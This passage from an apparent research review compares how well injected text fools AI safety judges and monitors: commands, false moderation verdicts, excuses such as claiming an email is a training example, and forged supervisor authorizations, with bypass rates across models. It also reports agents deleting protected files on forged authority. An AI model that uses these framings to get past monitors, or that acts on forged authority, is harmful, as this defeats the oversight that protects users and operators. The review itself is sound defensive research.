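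Commands are also easy for simpler software to detect. Maloyan and Namiot tested their attacks on a filter that looks for typical phrases, such as orders to ignore instructions. It caught about 68% of the plain commands, but only about 42% of the attacks that surrounded a command with relevant-looking text.

Finally, commands tend to work less well on clear-cut items. AdvBench requests are blatantly harmful, so a judge has to reverse its verdict completely to pass one. The quality of a summary is partly a matter of taste, so a judge can raise a summary's score without contradicting anything obvious. Maloyan and Namiot's command succeeded 63.4% of the time when the task was to predict which answers people prefer, and 38.9% of the time in code review. Li, Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in results averaged over three attacks and four judges. Judges failed to choose the better answer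 in about 70% to 74% of cases for summaries of text and code, but in only 28% to 31% for logic, mathematics and factual knowledge. Not every judge fit this pattern. On mathematics, one small model failed 6.8% of the time and another 60.0%.

If commands fail partly because judges recognise them as attacks, a false statement should do better, as the best false approval did on Shieldstral.

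## Which framing works best when several are tested side by side?

In most side-by-side tests, a false statement that the content has already passed a check works better than an order or a bare claim of permission. But the ranking changes with the judge and the question the judge has to answer, and some of the largest effects come from excuses.

In the broadest comparison, in October 2026, Li and colleagues gave eight safety judges the same judge-directed text on several tasks. Jev let through up to 29% of flagged phishing emails when false approvals were added, though the same approvals never got a harmful request past it.

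### The same text for eight judges

Five of the eight judges were prompted models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol, and GLM 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3. The other three were Jev and two guard models from Meta, Llama Guard 3 and Prompt Guard 2. Prompt Guard 2 looks only for jailbreaks and for instructions hidden in text. Li and colleagues rewrote Jev's questions as instructions for the prompted models and applied the same thresholds to their answers. Each judge then received the same added content in its own input format.

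| Task | Material | What the judge decides |
|---|---|---|
| Moderation | Harmful and harmless requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set | Whether to pass the request, using Jev's five recommended questions |
| Injection detection | Tool results from InjecAgent, a public set of attacks on agents | Whether the result contains an instruction aimed at the assistant |
| Routing | The same InjecAgent cases | Whether the assistant should finish the user's task or do what the attacker wants |
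| Phishing detection | Emails from a public collection of 18,650 | Whether the email is phishing or legitimate |

Most conditions had 100 cases, and the cases were the same for every judge. The guard models were included only where the answer was a single yes or no.

Jev and the prompted judges performed almost the same on injection detection and routing. All six judges detected 95% to 98% of the hidden instructions with no false alarms, and none chose the attacker's action in more than 1% of the two-option routing cases. But when the instruction was present, Jev's average probability for the attacker's action rose by 6.4 percentage points, compared with at most 1.5 points for any prompted judge. Li and colleagues can't tell whether Jev is easier to sway or its probabilities are only more sensitive near zero. Either way, a developer who acts on the probabilities would rank the judges differently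 from one who looks only at the chosen action.

### On moderation, hardly anything works

Commands and excuses, such as a claim to be a licensed researcher, got at most 1% of flagged requests past Jev and at most 6% past any prompted judge. One text that Li and colleagues group with the commands falsely claims that a safety team has reviewed the request and classified it as safe. This false approval did no better than the rest.

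The 6% came from the researcher claim on GPT-6 Astra. Li and colleagues call this a small but real effect because its interval, 1% to 13%, excludes zero. But GPT-6 Astra changes 7.5% of its moderation decisions when given the same input again, so by their own standard the 6% isn't evidence of an effect.

Eight false approvals were structured data that imitated the records other software might attach to a message. None got any of the 79 flagged requests past Jev, though some got up to 9% of them past a prompted judge.

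A flat denial did slightly better on Jev. When the message ended with a sentence denying that it sought help with harm or crime, 6% of the flagged requests passed (interval 1% to 13%), which is only about five requests. Still, the denial is close to an asserted verdict, because it answers one of the questions in Jev's filter.

Reassurance can also make judges more likely to flag harmless requests. Li and colleagues tested harmless requests with an added sentence that admitted the wording might sound alarming and promised that the request was legitimate. The GLM judges' false-alarm rates rose from 9–12% to 19–31%. The rates for Jev and the GPT judges didn't change by more than their usual noise.

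### On phishing, asserted verdicts work better than authority claims

The false claims of approval that had failed on moderation worked on phishing emails. The table shows their effect on Jev, which flagged 62 of the 100 emails when nothing was added. The email counts were calculated from the published percentages.

| What the added text claims | Bypass rate on Jev | Emails that passed, out of 62 |
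|---|---|---|
| An administrator has approved the email, or the system itself vouches for it | 3–5% | 2–3 |
| A spam check found nothing wrong | 10% | 6 |
| The threat level is zero | 13% | 8 |
| Moderation found the email safe | 19% | 12 |
| An earlier moderation service found it legitimate | 24% | 15 |
| The two moderation claims together | 29% | 18 |

Li and colleagues conclude that a false entry works when it states a verdict on the content and fails when it only claims authority. Every row covers the same 62 emails, so McNemar's paired test applies, and the totals are enough to give a range for its p-value. If authority claims and asserted verdicts were equally effective, a split at least as uneven as 15 emails against 3 would occur between 0.05% and 0.8% of the time, depending on how many emails passed under both. For 8 against 3, the range is 6% to 23%. The best asserted verdicts therefore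 clearly beat the authority claims, but the weaker ones may not. Combining the two moderation claims got only three more emails passed than the better claim alone, which could easily be chance.

Success depends on more than the kind of claim. In further tests, some asserted verdicts got 3% to 5% of the emails past Jev, no more than the authority claims did, while a closely related one reached 18%. These texts differed mainly in how Li and colleagues named and placed the entry. The authority group also included an asserted verdict, because in the moderation version of the test, the text that posed as a system message declared the content safe. Only the administrator's approval was purely an authority claim, and one example is weak support for a general rule about authority.

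All the texts in the table were structured data, not sentences in the email. The rates therefore apply to an attacker who controls such data, and a fraudster who can only write a line in the email body may succeed less often.

Jev wasn't the weakest judge on this task. The next table shows each judge's results with the two combined moderation claims and on clean emails, which had nothing added. The last column is the clean detection rate multiplied by the share of detections that survived the claims.

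| Judge | Clean detection rate | False-alarm rate | Bypass rate | Phishing emails still caught per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 62% | 0% | 29% | 44 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64% | 0% | 33% | 43 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61% | 0% | 28% | 44 |
| GLM judges | 77–81% | 0–1% | 8–11% | 68–75 |

The GLM judges caught more phishing without an attack and lost fewer of those detections under attack. Their bypass rates also cover harder emails that the other judges missed, which are probably the easiest detections to reverse. Among the judges listed, the GLM judges are the better phishing filters for a developer with or without an attack, provided their slower decisions are acceptable.

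### Do other tests rank the claims in the same order?

*Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) comes closest to an independent check. It tested agent judges that inspect the record of another agent's work. A note asserting that a category applied to the work swayed these judges far more than a note asking them to check whether it applied. A note that named a source but asserted nothing had about the same effect as filler text of equal length. This fits the weak result for citing authority alone on phishing emails.

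Attributing the note to an authority helped when the note also asserted something. The effect was largest when the note was attributed to an expert in the field and smallest when it was attributed to an earlier AI judge, and "definitely" worked better than "might". But on four of the five datasets, a false claim of failure overturned more correct verdicts than a false claim of success. A fraudster needs the judge to be too lenient, so the average effect of an assertion may overstate the potential gain from fraud.

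Kanwat's tests, described above, had mixed results. False approvals worked better than commands on Shieldstral, but on gpt-oss-safeguard, demanding a label worked better than asserting that the content was safe.

*JevBreak* (Birur, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that claims that a decision had already been made worked better than plain commands on decision models, although the texts making those claims also contained a command. However, Hu and colleagues found that once software searched for the most effective wording, commands did at least as well on Jev as arguments and opinions.

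*DecisionRobust* compared four ways of pushing a particular answer: a plain order, an instruction to recheck, a short note and repetition of the answer. None was the most effective on all six decision models. When the text was added to the material under review, the instruction to recheck worked best on Jev, changing 31.6% of its correct decisions, compared with 22.2% for a plain order. Repetition worked best on three other models. The tasks ranged from choosing a software tool to judging whether a product matched a search. Li and colleagues found that the same version of Jev resisted commands almost perfectly on moderation, so that resistance doesn't extend to all tasks.

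The ranking of framings may also change from one model to another, and the choice of judge can matter more than the framing. *To Jev or Not to Jev* gave judges pairs of chatbot answers and added text to the worse one. On Kev-4B, a small open decision model, a note to the evaluator reversed 32.2% of correct verdicts and a fake system message reversed 8.8%. On DReX-Max, one of the strongest decision models in the test, the note reversed none and the fake system message reversed 5.1%. Across 14 decision models, the note's reversal rate ranged from 0% to 49%.

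### The claim that an email is a training example

The largest effect in the comparison by Li and colleagues came from an excuse, a single added sentence saying that the email was a training example and not a real attack. Llama Guard 3 had flagged only 52 of 100 phishing emails without the sentence. With it, the model passed 62% of those 52, so it caught only about 20. The same sentence got between 0% and 28% of flagged emails past the prompted judges, and none past Jev.

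Llama Guard 3 gave the same verdict every time on identical emails, so random variation isn't the cause. But some of the effect could come from adding text of any kind, since harmless text also got many flagged items past the smaller version that Kanwat tested. It is therefore unclear how much of the 62% depends on the excuse itself.

Prompt Guard 2 showed the opposite effect. Li and colleagues tested it on hidden instructions instead of phishing, and the training claim raised the share of cases it flagged from 66% to 100%. They suggest that a model trained to find injected text treats a sentence about the input as a sign of an attack. That is plausible, but the result may overstate the effect. Prompt Guard 2's median score on these cases was 0.002, and it would have flagged nothing at the normal threshold of 0.5. Li and colleagues therefore set a much lower threshold, at which a small change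 in score could turn a pass into a flag.

The two guard models show that specialised training doesn't determine how a judge responds to an excuse. Both come from Meta and are built to filter text, yet one became far more lenient and the other stricter.

A test on phishing websites also found that excuses work well. In *Clouding the Mirror*, Koide, Nakano and Chiba (2026) built fake login pages for ten well-known brands and asked four general-purpose models whether each page was phishing. The models identified every page as phishing when nothing was added. The researchers then inserted 25 messages, often where a visitor wouldn't see them. Some messages assigned the model a new role, some tried to break the format of its answer, and some excused the page as education, research or training.

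The excuses were the most effective group. With a minimal prompt, they succeeded 58.3% of the time on GPT-5 and 97.3% on Grok 4 Fast, compared with 39.9% and 65.1% for all the messages together. None of the main groups was made up of asserted verdicts, so we can't tell from this test whether those would have done better. Koide and colleagues count a refusal or an unreadable answer as a success, because either one breaks an automatic filter, so their rates are not strictly bypass rates. They also tested older models than Li and colleagues did. Both differences may help explain why a similar excuse had much less effect on the GPT and GLM judges.

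### Asking only for a general explanation

On moderation, one added sentence worked far better than any command, claim of approval or excuse. It asked for a general explanation of why someone might do the harmful thing, for a slide teaching people to spot warning signs. The original harmful request stayed in the message word for word. The added sentence got 56% of flagged requests past GPT-6 Astra but only 9% past Jev.

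The sentence gives a purpose and narrows the request. Li and colleagues ran a follow-up experiment to test which part mattered. The table shows the bypass rates for each part and for both together, along with each judge's results on requests with nothing added.

| Judge | Clean detection rate | False-alarm rate | Teaching purpose | General explanation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 79% | 27% | 0% | 0% | 9% |
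| GPT-6 Astra | 79% | 15% | 6% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81% | 17% | 5% | 57% | 54% |
| GLM-5.3 | 88% | 12% | 1% | 53% | 26% |
| GLM-5.2 | 81% | 9% | 0% | 55% | 26% |
| GLM-5.1 | 89% | 12% | 0% | 32% | 15% |

For the prompted judges, narrowing the request produced the whole effect. Adding the teaching purpose made no difference to the GPT judges and roughly halved the rate on the GLM judges. Li and colleagues suggest that describing the content as training material marks the topic as dangerous. Jev passed no requests with either part alone and seven with both. That difference would arise by chance about 1.6% of the time, so the effect is probably real, but it is small.

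In the condition that tested the purpose alone, Li and colleagues replaced the request for a general explanation with a statement that the details should stay in. A judge might have passed more messages without that statement. The experiment shows that a teaching purpose is not enough to get a request for full detail past a judge, but it doesn't show that the purpose has no effect.

Passing these messages isn't necessarily a mistake, because a general answer may do little harm. The filter's criteria are whether the message is a request for help with harm or crime and how much damage could follow if the assistant complied. By those criteria, the GPT judges were arguably right and Jev too strict. According to Li and colleagues, Jev scores the harmful request inside the message, while the prompted judges score the requested answer. When the request was for a general explanation, Jev's average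 severity score fell by only 0.31 points, about a quarter as much as the prompted judges' scores.

The case for blocking is that the assistant still receives the full harmful request and might answer it. Two similar additions, one asking for a high-level outline and one calling the request a thought experiment, got at most 8% of requests past any judge, so the judges don't accept every vague or hypothetical framing. Whether blocking is needed depends on whether the assistant keeps to the narrower question, which Li and colleagues didn't measure. A developer who can't count on the assistant to do so has a reason to prefer Jev's stricter reading.

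### Clear rules or overall judgment?

Li and colleagues attribute Jev's uneven record to the kind of task. They call moderation and injection detection rule-based, because the judge only has to check the text for a listed hazard or an instruction. They call phishing detection judgment-based, because no single cue decides it and the judge has to weigh the sender, links, urgency and tone together. The judge could then treat a false verdict as one more piece of evidence.

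The same type of false approval got none of 79 requests past Jev but 15 of 62 emails, a difference that chance can't explain. The cause of the difference is much less certain, for several reasons.

Li and colleagues acknowledge that phishing is their only judgment-based task, but they also tried the false approvals on only one rule-based task, moderation. The two tests differed in many ways, any of which could explain the difference in results.

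One difference is the threshold. To pass a request, Jev has to give all four yes/no questions in its filter a probability below 0.35. To pass an email, it only has to give "phishing" a probability below 0.5. Suppose that Jev starts at 0.9 in both cases, which means odds of 9 to 1 that the content is bad. The added text has to cut those odds by a factor of 9 to get the email through:

$$\frac{0.9/0.1}{0.5/0.5} = 9, \qquad \frac{0.9/0.1}{0.35/0.65} \approx 16.7$$

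For the request, the factor is almost 17, even if only one question stands in the way.

The moderation filter also differs in asking whether the message is a jailbreak. Two of the false approvals raised Jev's answer to that question, so the attempt to deceive the filter became a reason to flag the message. The phishing test asked only one question, so a suspicious addition could count against the email only if Jev treated it as a sign of phishing.

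Other studies suggest that the form of the question matters. When *To Jev or Not to Jev* asked a newer version of Jev to choose between two answers, the note to the evaluator reversed 23.3% of its correct verdicts. Replacing the choice with a checklist of yes/no questions about each answer lowered the rate for Jev and for every other vulnerable decision model except one. The task stayed the same, but the checklist also removed the side-by-side comparison, so the number of questions may not be the cause.

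Even the arrangement of the request can determine whether an edit to the answers sways the judge. In *Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges* (2026), Jev graded 200 wrong answers. With one arrangement, Jev accepted 2 of them before a trivial edit to the answers and 52 after it. With another, Jev rejected all 200 both before and after the edit.

The flagged emails may also have been closer calls than the flagged moderation requests. Only 5 of the 79 moderation requests that Jev flagged were within 0.2 of its threshold for blocking. Jev missed 38% of the phishing emails, which suggests that it was less sure about many of the ones it caught. The other judges fit this pattern. The combined claims eliminated 28% to 33% of detections for judges that had caught 61% to 64% of the phishing, but only 8% to 11% for judges that had caught 77% to 81%. A judge's uncertainty may be related to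 its overall judgment, but they aren't the same. If uncertainty is the cause, a false verdict should also work on borderline moderation requests and fail on blatant phishing.

Kanwat's results challenge the explanation more directly, because they show that a clear rule doesn't protect every judge. False claims of approval got up to 19% of flagged items past Shieldstral, and these items were ordinary harmful content of the kind that Li and colleagues call rule-based.

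The finding that Jev's resistance depends on the task is therefore solid, so a developer shouldn't assume that a good result on moderation carries over to email. The reason for the difference is still unknown. A useful next experiment would test Jev on the same phishing emails with the 0.35 threshold and several yes/no questions, including one about attempts to influence the filter. If the false verdicts stopped working, the settings would explain the difference better than the kind of task does.

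### Do resistant judges raise more false alarms?

Jev resisted added text best on moderation but also had the most false alarms, flagging 27% of harmless requests. Li and colleagues attribute both results to Jev's strictness. The harmless requests were deliberately similar to the harmful ones, so the rate in ordinary traffic would probably be lower, but the comparison with other judges still holds. GLM-5.2 detected slightly more harmful requests than Jev and flagged a third as many harmless ones.

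The five prompted judges show no trade-off between avoiding false alarms and resisting being swayed. The two GPT judges had more false alarms than the GLM judges, yet were at least as easy to sway with the request for a general explanation. Jev alone can't establish a general rule. On phishing, it had no false alarms and was easy to sway, which would fit a trade-off, but the GLM judges had almost no false alarms and were much harder to sway.

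How strict a judge seems depends partly on where its developer sets the threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful items and makes each one harder to get past the judge, but it also flags more harmless ones. Error rates also depend on the material being judged. *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of reasoning models, compared 18 guard models and found that the ShieldGemma models had far more false alarms than misses, but in Kanwat's test, one ShieldGemma model missed 72% of the harmful items. A false-alarm rate measured on one collection is therefore a poor guide to the rate on another. In *TRACE*, PolyGuard-8B did fairly well on both counts, missing 9.58% of harmful prompts and flagging 9.11% of harmless ones.

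The most direct evidence comes from changing one model's instructions and measuring both rates again. Koide and colleagues did this with a defence that tells the model to distrust the page, looks up the brand's real web addresses and checks the answer's format. They measured false alarms on 250 legitimate but little-known websites.

| Model | Attack success, minimal prompt | Attack success, with defence | False alarms, minimal prompt | False alarms, with defence |
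|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.9% | 0.3% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 65.1% | 26.1% | 5.2% | 4.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 61.7% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 64.7% | 36.7% | 6.5% | 25.2% |

GPT-5 became almost immune to these messages without flagging more legitimate sites, so greater resistance doesn't have to mean more false alarms. Gemma 3, the smallest of the four models, improved less, and its false alarms rose sharply, to one legitimate site in four with the defence in place. Some of its added resistance may just come from being more likely to call any page phishing.

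## Why would a judge believe an unverified claim of authorization?

A statement that the compliance department approved an email would, if true, be a good reason to think the email is harmless, and developers want a judge to weigh such reasons. By contrast, an order telling a mail filter to mark the email as legitimate contains no information about the email, so a judge loses nothing by ignoring it.

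A judge can therefore accept a false approval while following its developer's instructions. According to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted digital investigations, most current defences don't help because they assume that an injection arrives as an instruction.

### The approval note as evidence

Bayes' rule gives the weight that an approval note deserves. It multiplies the odds that the content is harmful by a ratio comparing how often harmful and harmless content carry such a note:

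$$\frac{P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{note})}{P(\text{harmless} \mid \text{note})} = \frac{P(\text{harmful})}{P(\text{harmless})} \times \frac{P(\text{note} \mid \text{harmful})}{P(\text{note} \mid \text{harmless})}$$

Suppose a judge puts the odds that an email is harmful at 9 to 1, or 90%. It then reads an approval note in the email, and it treats such notes as 20 times more likely to appear in harmless emails than in harmful ones. The odds of harm fall to 9 to 20, or about 31%, so the email would get past a filter that flags at 50%.

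A factor of 20 could be right in a company where only the compliance department can attach the note. If anyone can type it, fraudsters can add it as easily as honest senders, so the factor should be near 1 and the odds of a scam should stay near 9 to 1. The note may even count against the email. If 2% of ordinary emails and 10% of scams carried one, the odds of a scam would rise to 45 to 1, a probability of about 98%.

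On this account, the judge mistakenly trusts a note that anyone could have written as if only the right people could have written it. This could happen in at least two ways. People who mention an approval in ordinary writing are usually telling the truth, so a model trained on such writing may have learned to believe them. The judge may also be unable to tell a genuine approval from a typed imitation, because the two can be identical word for word. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) makes a related point using Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity. In that theory, whether a flow of information is appropriate depends on its content, who sends it, who receives it and under what conditions it is authorized. A judge that sees only the content lacks most of this information.

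Language models don't literally do this calculation, but the account makes testable predictions. A claim should matter less when the content is blatantly harmful. If the odds start at 99 to 1, the same factor of 20 leaves a probability of 83%, and the judge still flags the email. A claim should also matter more when it bears directly on the judge's question. A manager's permission nearly settles whether a payment may go out, but it is weaker evidence about whether an email is phishing. This may be why bare authority claims had so little effect on phishing emails.

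Finally, a claim should have little influence on a judge that can easily check the matter itself. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* cites a test by Thornton (2026) on eight models that review code. Planted comments about an earlier audit made no significant difference to their verdicts, which fits, since the models could read the code themselves. But *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) found that judges may neglect evidence they do have. In its test, four judges had the texts of documents and a publisher's record of which ones had been replaced, and had to say whether cited documents were still in force. When some replacements were missing from the record, the judges caught markedly fewer outdated citations than they did from the texts alone. Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete reversed most of the drop for three of the four judges.

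### Made-up facts against pressure

In *The Follow-Up Effect*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this difference between evidence and pressure on models that approve or deny refunds, insurance claims and similar requests. Their task resembles a safety judge's, because the models apply written rules to text that an interested party partly controls. Each model received the rules, a fact sheet labelled verified and a customer's note labelled unverified. In 130 requests, the fact sheet lacked exactly one required item, such as a receipt, so the correct answer was to deny.

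The researchers changed only the customer's note. One version contained a made-up fact that would fill the gap, another insulted and threatened the reviewer, and a third claimed a supervisor had already approved the request. The table's last three columns show the change in wrong approvals, in percentage points, compared with a neutral note.

| Model | Reasoning | Wrong approvals, neutral note | Made-up fact | Pressure | Forged supervisor approval |
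|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Off | 14.4% | +19.8 | −1.5 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Off | 5.6% | +5.7 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Off | 0.5% | +8.9 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Seed-2.0-Mini | Off | 5.9% | +22.1 | −1.3 | −2.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | On | 0.3% | +0.6 | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | On | 0.0% | +1.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | On | 0.0% | +4.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
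| Seed-2.0-Mini | On | 9.5% | +28.2 | −4.1 | +32.6 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | On | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Made-up facts raised wrong approvals for every model family with reasoning off, while pressure never raised them by more than 1 point. Emotional appeals and arguments from the existing facts added at most 3.1 points. The evidence account predicts this pattern, because an insult gives no reason to think that the receipt exists. However, the design favored made-up facts, because each request lacked only one item, which a single false statement could supply.

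The forged approval clearly worked in only one of the nine settings. The reviewers had instructions to apply the rules to the verified facts, and a supervisor's sign-off didn't supply the missing item. The exception was Seed-2.0-Mini, which approved 42.1% of the requests with reasoning on and 3.6% with it off. Turning reasoning on therefore doesn't always make a model more sceptical. The forged note also combined the claim of authority with a command to record an approval.

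The same false fact worked better when it came after the original request than when it was part of it. In one case, Claude Haiku 5.5 denied an insurance claim for lack of proof, and the customer falsely replied that a receipt was attached. The model then approved the claim because "the customer has now supplied a store receipt", although it had rejected the same words in the original request. To remove the influence of the denial, Yao and colleagues sent false facts after a reviewer's message that only acknowledged the request. In six of seven settings, approval rates were higher than when the request included the same facts, by up to 43 percentage points, and a repeat of the test confirmed the gap in four.

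A model may read a later message as an update that isn't in the fact sheet yet. When the researchers added a line saying the records had been rechecked and had not changed, only Seed-2.0-Mini with reasoning on still showed a significant gap. The line also made several models stricter about facts in the original request, so it may have worked partly as a general warning.

### An unsupported authorization and nine monitors

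*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, September 2026) reports the most direct test of authorization claims on safety judges. Hu prompted nine open-weight models from 2024, with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, to act as judges, which the paper calls monitors. The judges had to approve or refuse items from two public collections. WildGuard contains harmful and harmless prompts, and ATBench contains unsafe and safe actions that an agent proposes to take with its tools.

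Hu showed every item to the monitors under four conditions:

- **No claim:** the item appeared alone.
- **Marked unverified:** a note reported that a supervisor had authorized the action, and labelled this as unverified.
- **Status missing:** the same note appeared without that label.
- **Marked verified:** the note carried a label stating that the authorization was verified.

The table shows the average probability of approval. The rows for harmless and safe items are averages of Hu's figures for each model.

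| Items | No claim | Marked unverified | Status missing | Marked verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard, 754 harmful | .156 | .225 | .298 | .365 |
| WildGuard, 971 harmless | .506 | .615 | .732 | .791 |
| ATBench, 250 unsafe | .530 | .629 | .735 | .764 |
| ATBench, 250 safe | .716 | .789 | .863 | .883 |

Adding the unsupported authorization raised the monitors' average probability of approving harmful WildGuard prompts from .156 to .298 and unsafe ATBench actions from .530 to .735. The monitors lost a net 17% or so of the refusals they would otherwise have made on WildGuard, and about 44% on ATBench. These percentages are the nearest equivalent to a bypass rate, but they are calculated from average probabilities rather than counts of changed verdicts.

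Approval rose for every monitor. On WildGuard's harmful prompts, the increase ranged from 2.5 percentage points for OLMo-2-7B to 32.4 for Gemma-2-9B. On ATBench, Gemma's approval of unsafe actions rose from a third to 95%. Extra text alone is unlikely to explain the increases, because the note marked as unverified was slightly longer but had a smaller average effect.

The monitors also approved more harmless items. On WildGuard, approval rose by 23 points for harmless prompts and 14 for harmful ones, so the claim made the monitors more lenient but no worse at telling the two apart. They were already poor filters, refusing about half of the harmless prompts without the claim. On ATBench, the claim did make them worse at telling safe actions from unsafe ones, and the gap between the two shrank from 19 points to 13.

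The "verified" label is also only text. Hu uses it to represent a properly checked authorization, but the monitors could not confirm it, and the label raised approval of harmful prompts further, to .365. An attacker who can write a claim into the content can also write that label.

### Actions that depend on permission

Hu also wrote 40 actions that would be acceptable only with permission, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a dashboard or issuing a $480 refund. This test used a slightly different set of nine open-weight monitors and added two hosted models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-4o-mini. The table shows how often six of the eleven monitors approved the actions.

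| Monitor | No claim | Marked unverified | Status missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.3% | 5.2% | 60.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 75.1% | 8.9% | 97.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.5% | 6.0% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.0% | 48.0% | 99.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 4.0% | 99.4% | 99.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 91.7% | 100% | 100% |

The effects are much larger than on WildGuard, as the evidence account predicts for borderline actions where permission decides the answer. The first four monitors approved actions less often when an authorization was marked as unverified than when there was none, so they seem to have treated the label as a warning. Qwen2.5-3B instead refused nearly everything without a claim and approved nearly everything with one, even if it was marked as unverified.

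The warning made some monitors more cautious even about harmless requests. Llama-3.1-8B approved 70% of 16 routine, harmless requests when the authorization had no status and 40% when it was marked unverified. Removing the label in this test also removed the statement of who had made the claim, so the difference reflects both changes. When Hu varied the wording, the label mattered more than the source. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of the actions when told only that the requester had reported the authorization, and 16% when told that the authorization was unverified.

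### How the word "unverified" gets lost

An agent often consists of several models that pass text to one another. One proposes an action, another summarizes the discussion, another shortens the summary for storage, and the judge sees what is left. Each step can keep a claim but drop the warning that it is unverified. Hu calls this verification-status laundering, and it can happen without an attacker. The judge may then see a customer's unsupported statement recorded as fact in the system's own notes.

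Hu checked 60 summaries by five models and 250 shortened memory notes by another set of five. Two stronger language models independently labelled whether each text still made clear that the authorization was unverified. The summaries completely omitted this caveat in 10% to 13% of cases, mostly because of the smallest summarizer. The memory notes omitted it in 36% to 90% of cases, depending on the model. Memory notes have to be short, and a model shortening them may cut a caveat before it cuts the action.

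Hu then ran a whole chain, with a small summarizer, a memory step and a separate monitor. With the warning intact, three monitors approved between 0% and 5% of the 40 permission-dependent actions, but they also refused between 47% and 100% of the harmless requests. After the chain removed the warning, they approved between 57% and 81% of the permission-dependent actions and refused none of the harmless requests. Their caution had come from the warning and had never depended much on whether the request was risky.

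Monitors can approve risky actions even when a summary keeps the wording about an authorization's status. When Hu used a better summarizer, that wording survived in 98% of cases instead of 59%, yet two monitors still approved 43% and 48% of the risky actions. The summaries typically stated the authorization in the main clause and put the caveat at the end, where it no longer clearly applied to that claim. Adding a standard warning to the end of notes that had lost the caveat lowered approval by 15 to 27 points, but approval remained between 41% and 69%. This test covered only 15 items per monitor.

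*Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Language Models* (2026) likewise found that a model can adopt the same assertion more or less often depending on its label. A claim's effect can therefore vary widely with how the surrounding software presents it.

### Agents that receive forged authority

More studies have tested claims of authority on agents than on judges. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026) tested 46 models as file-management assistants. Each assistant's stored memory contained an instruction to keep a folder and a forged instruction to delete it, which included a claim of high authority. GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro called the delete tool in every trial. Without the authority claim, they did so in 0%, 36% and 62% of trials, respectively.

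Anthropic's models made no such call in more than 2,400 trials. Claiming a higher rank also failed in all 300 trials, which covered five levels of rank but only two models. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 called the delete tool in 69.3% of trials when the request was mixed in with routine work.

The August version also reported that GPT-4.1-mini recognized the claim as fabricated in 98.7% of trials and deleted the files in 99.3%. The evidence account couldn't explain why a model would act on a claim it disbelieved. But Leong withdrew this interpretation in October. The original scoring had searched for keywords, and its count included responses that said there was no sign of a fabricated claim. In a repeat, GPT-4.1-mini examined the record, found it plausible and deleted the files in all 150 trials. Two language models reviewed the responses, and there was none that both judged to have called the claim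 fabricated.

Another of Leong's tests compared a claim of permission with a practical reason. The user asked an assistant with read-only access to delete files. The assistant made a delete call in 53 of 150 trials when a record contained a claim that its permissions had been raised, and in none when a record of equal length contained a practical reason instead. Only the claim of permission addressed the rule that blocked the deletion. But 50 of the 53 calls came from GPT-4.1-mini, a model from April 2025, and the much newer GPT-5.5 made none in 50 trials.

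When no rule prohibited deletion, the models did not need a claim of authority to act. In a further test, all ten models acted on a casual request from a colleague who gave a reason but claimed no special status, each in 71 to 150 of 150 trials. Six of them did so more often than they obeyed the forged authority. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 refused every request that came with emphatic official markings and carried out 84% of calm requests that claimed no authority. It seems to have treated an emphatic claim of authority as evidence of an attack, like the approval note that is more common on scams.

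The near-certain success on some models also depended on the wording. Leong tried 50 other forged-authority texts on 29 models, and only 1.2% of trials succeeded under the scoring rule fixed in advance. The rate rises to 12.9% under a rule that seems fairer, which also counts calls to delete a larger folder containing the protected one.

### Forgeries that contradict a genuine label

In Leong's tests, the assistant had no reliable information about which record to believe. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents better information. The surrounding software supplied a genuine label showing whether it had verified a document's author, and a list of what the current session was allowed to do. The researchers then put either a false author label or a false extension of the list inside the document. The agents had instructions to disregard such text.

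Agents carried out the unauthorized request in 25 of 300 runs, 8 with a false author label and 17 with a false extension. Six of the ten models never carried it out, but each was tested only 15 times per type of forgery, so Siu and colleagues can't rule out a true rate of up to 18.1%. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 11 of the 25 and MiniMax M2.7 for 9.

The forgeries may not have caused these failures. Siu and colleagues don't report how often the agents carried out the same 30 requests without forgeries. In the full benchmark, with the same genuine information and no forgeries, the agents carried out 8.3% of comparable requests from unverified authors and 17.1% of those outside the session's permissions. With forgeries, the rates were 5.3% and 11.3%. The 30 requests may have been easier to refuse than average, but the test gives no sign that false authority made these agents less careful overall.

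### Claimed authority in reviews

*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on long documents, including papers to review, résumés to screen and code changes to approve. These tasks are closer to judging than deleting files is. The injected text either gave an order in one of several standard ways or claimed to come from someone in charge, such as a conference's organizers. The table gives success rates for the two OpenAI models in the main comparison, GPT-4o from May 2024 and GPT-4.1 from April 2025.

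| Model | Task | No attack | Best other handwritten attack | Claimed authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Paper review | 2% | 56% | 82% |
| GPT-4o | Résumé screening | 5% | 18% | 76% |
| GPT-4o | Code review | 27% | 34% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 | Paper review | 1% | 60% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 | Résumé screening | 5% | 29% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1 | Code review | 27% | 41% | 86% |

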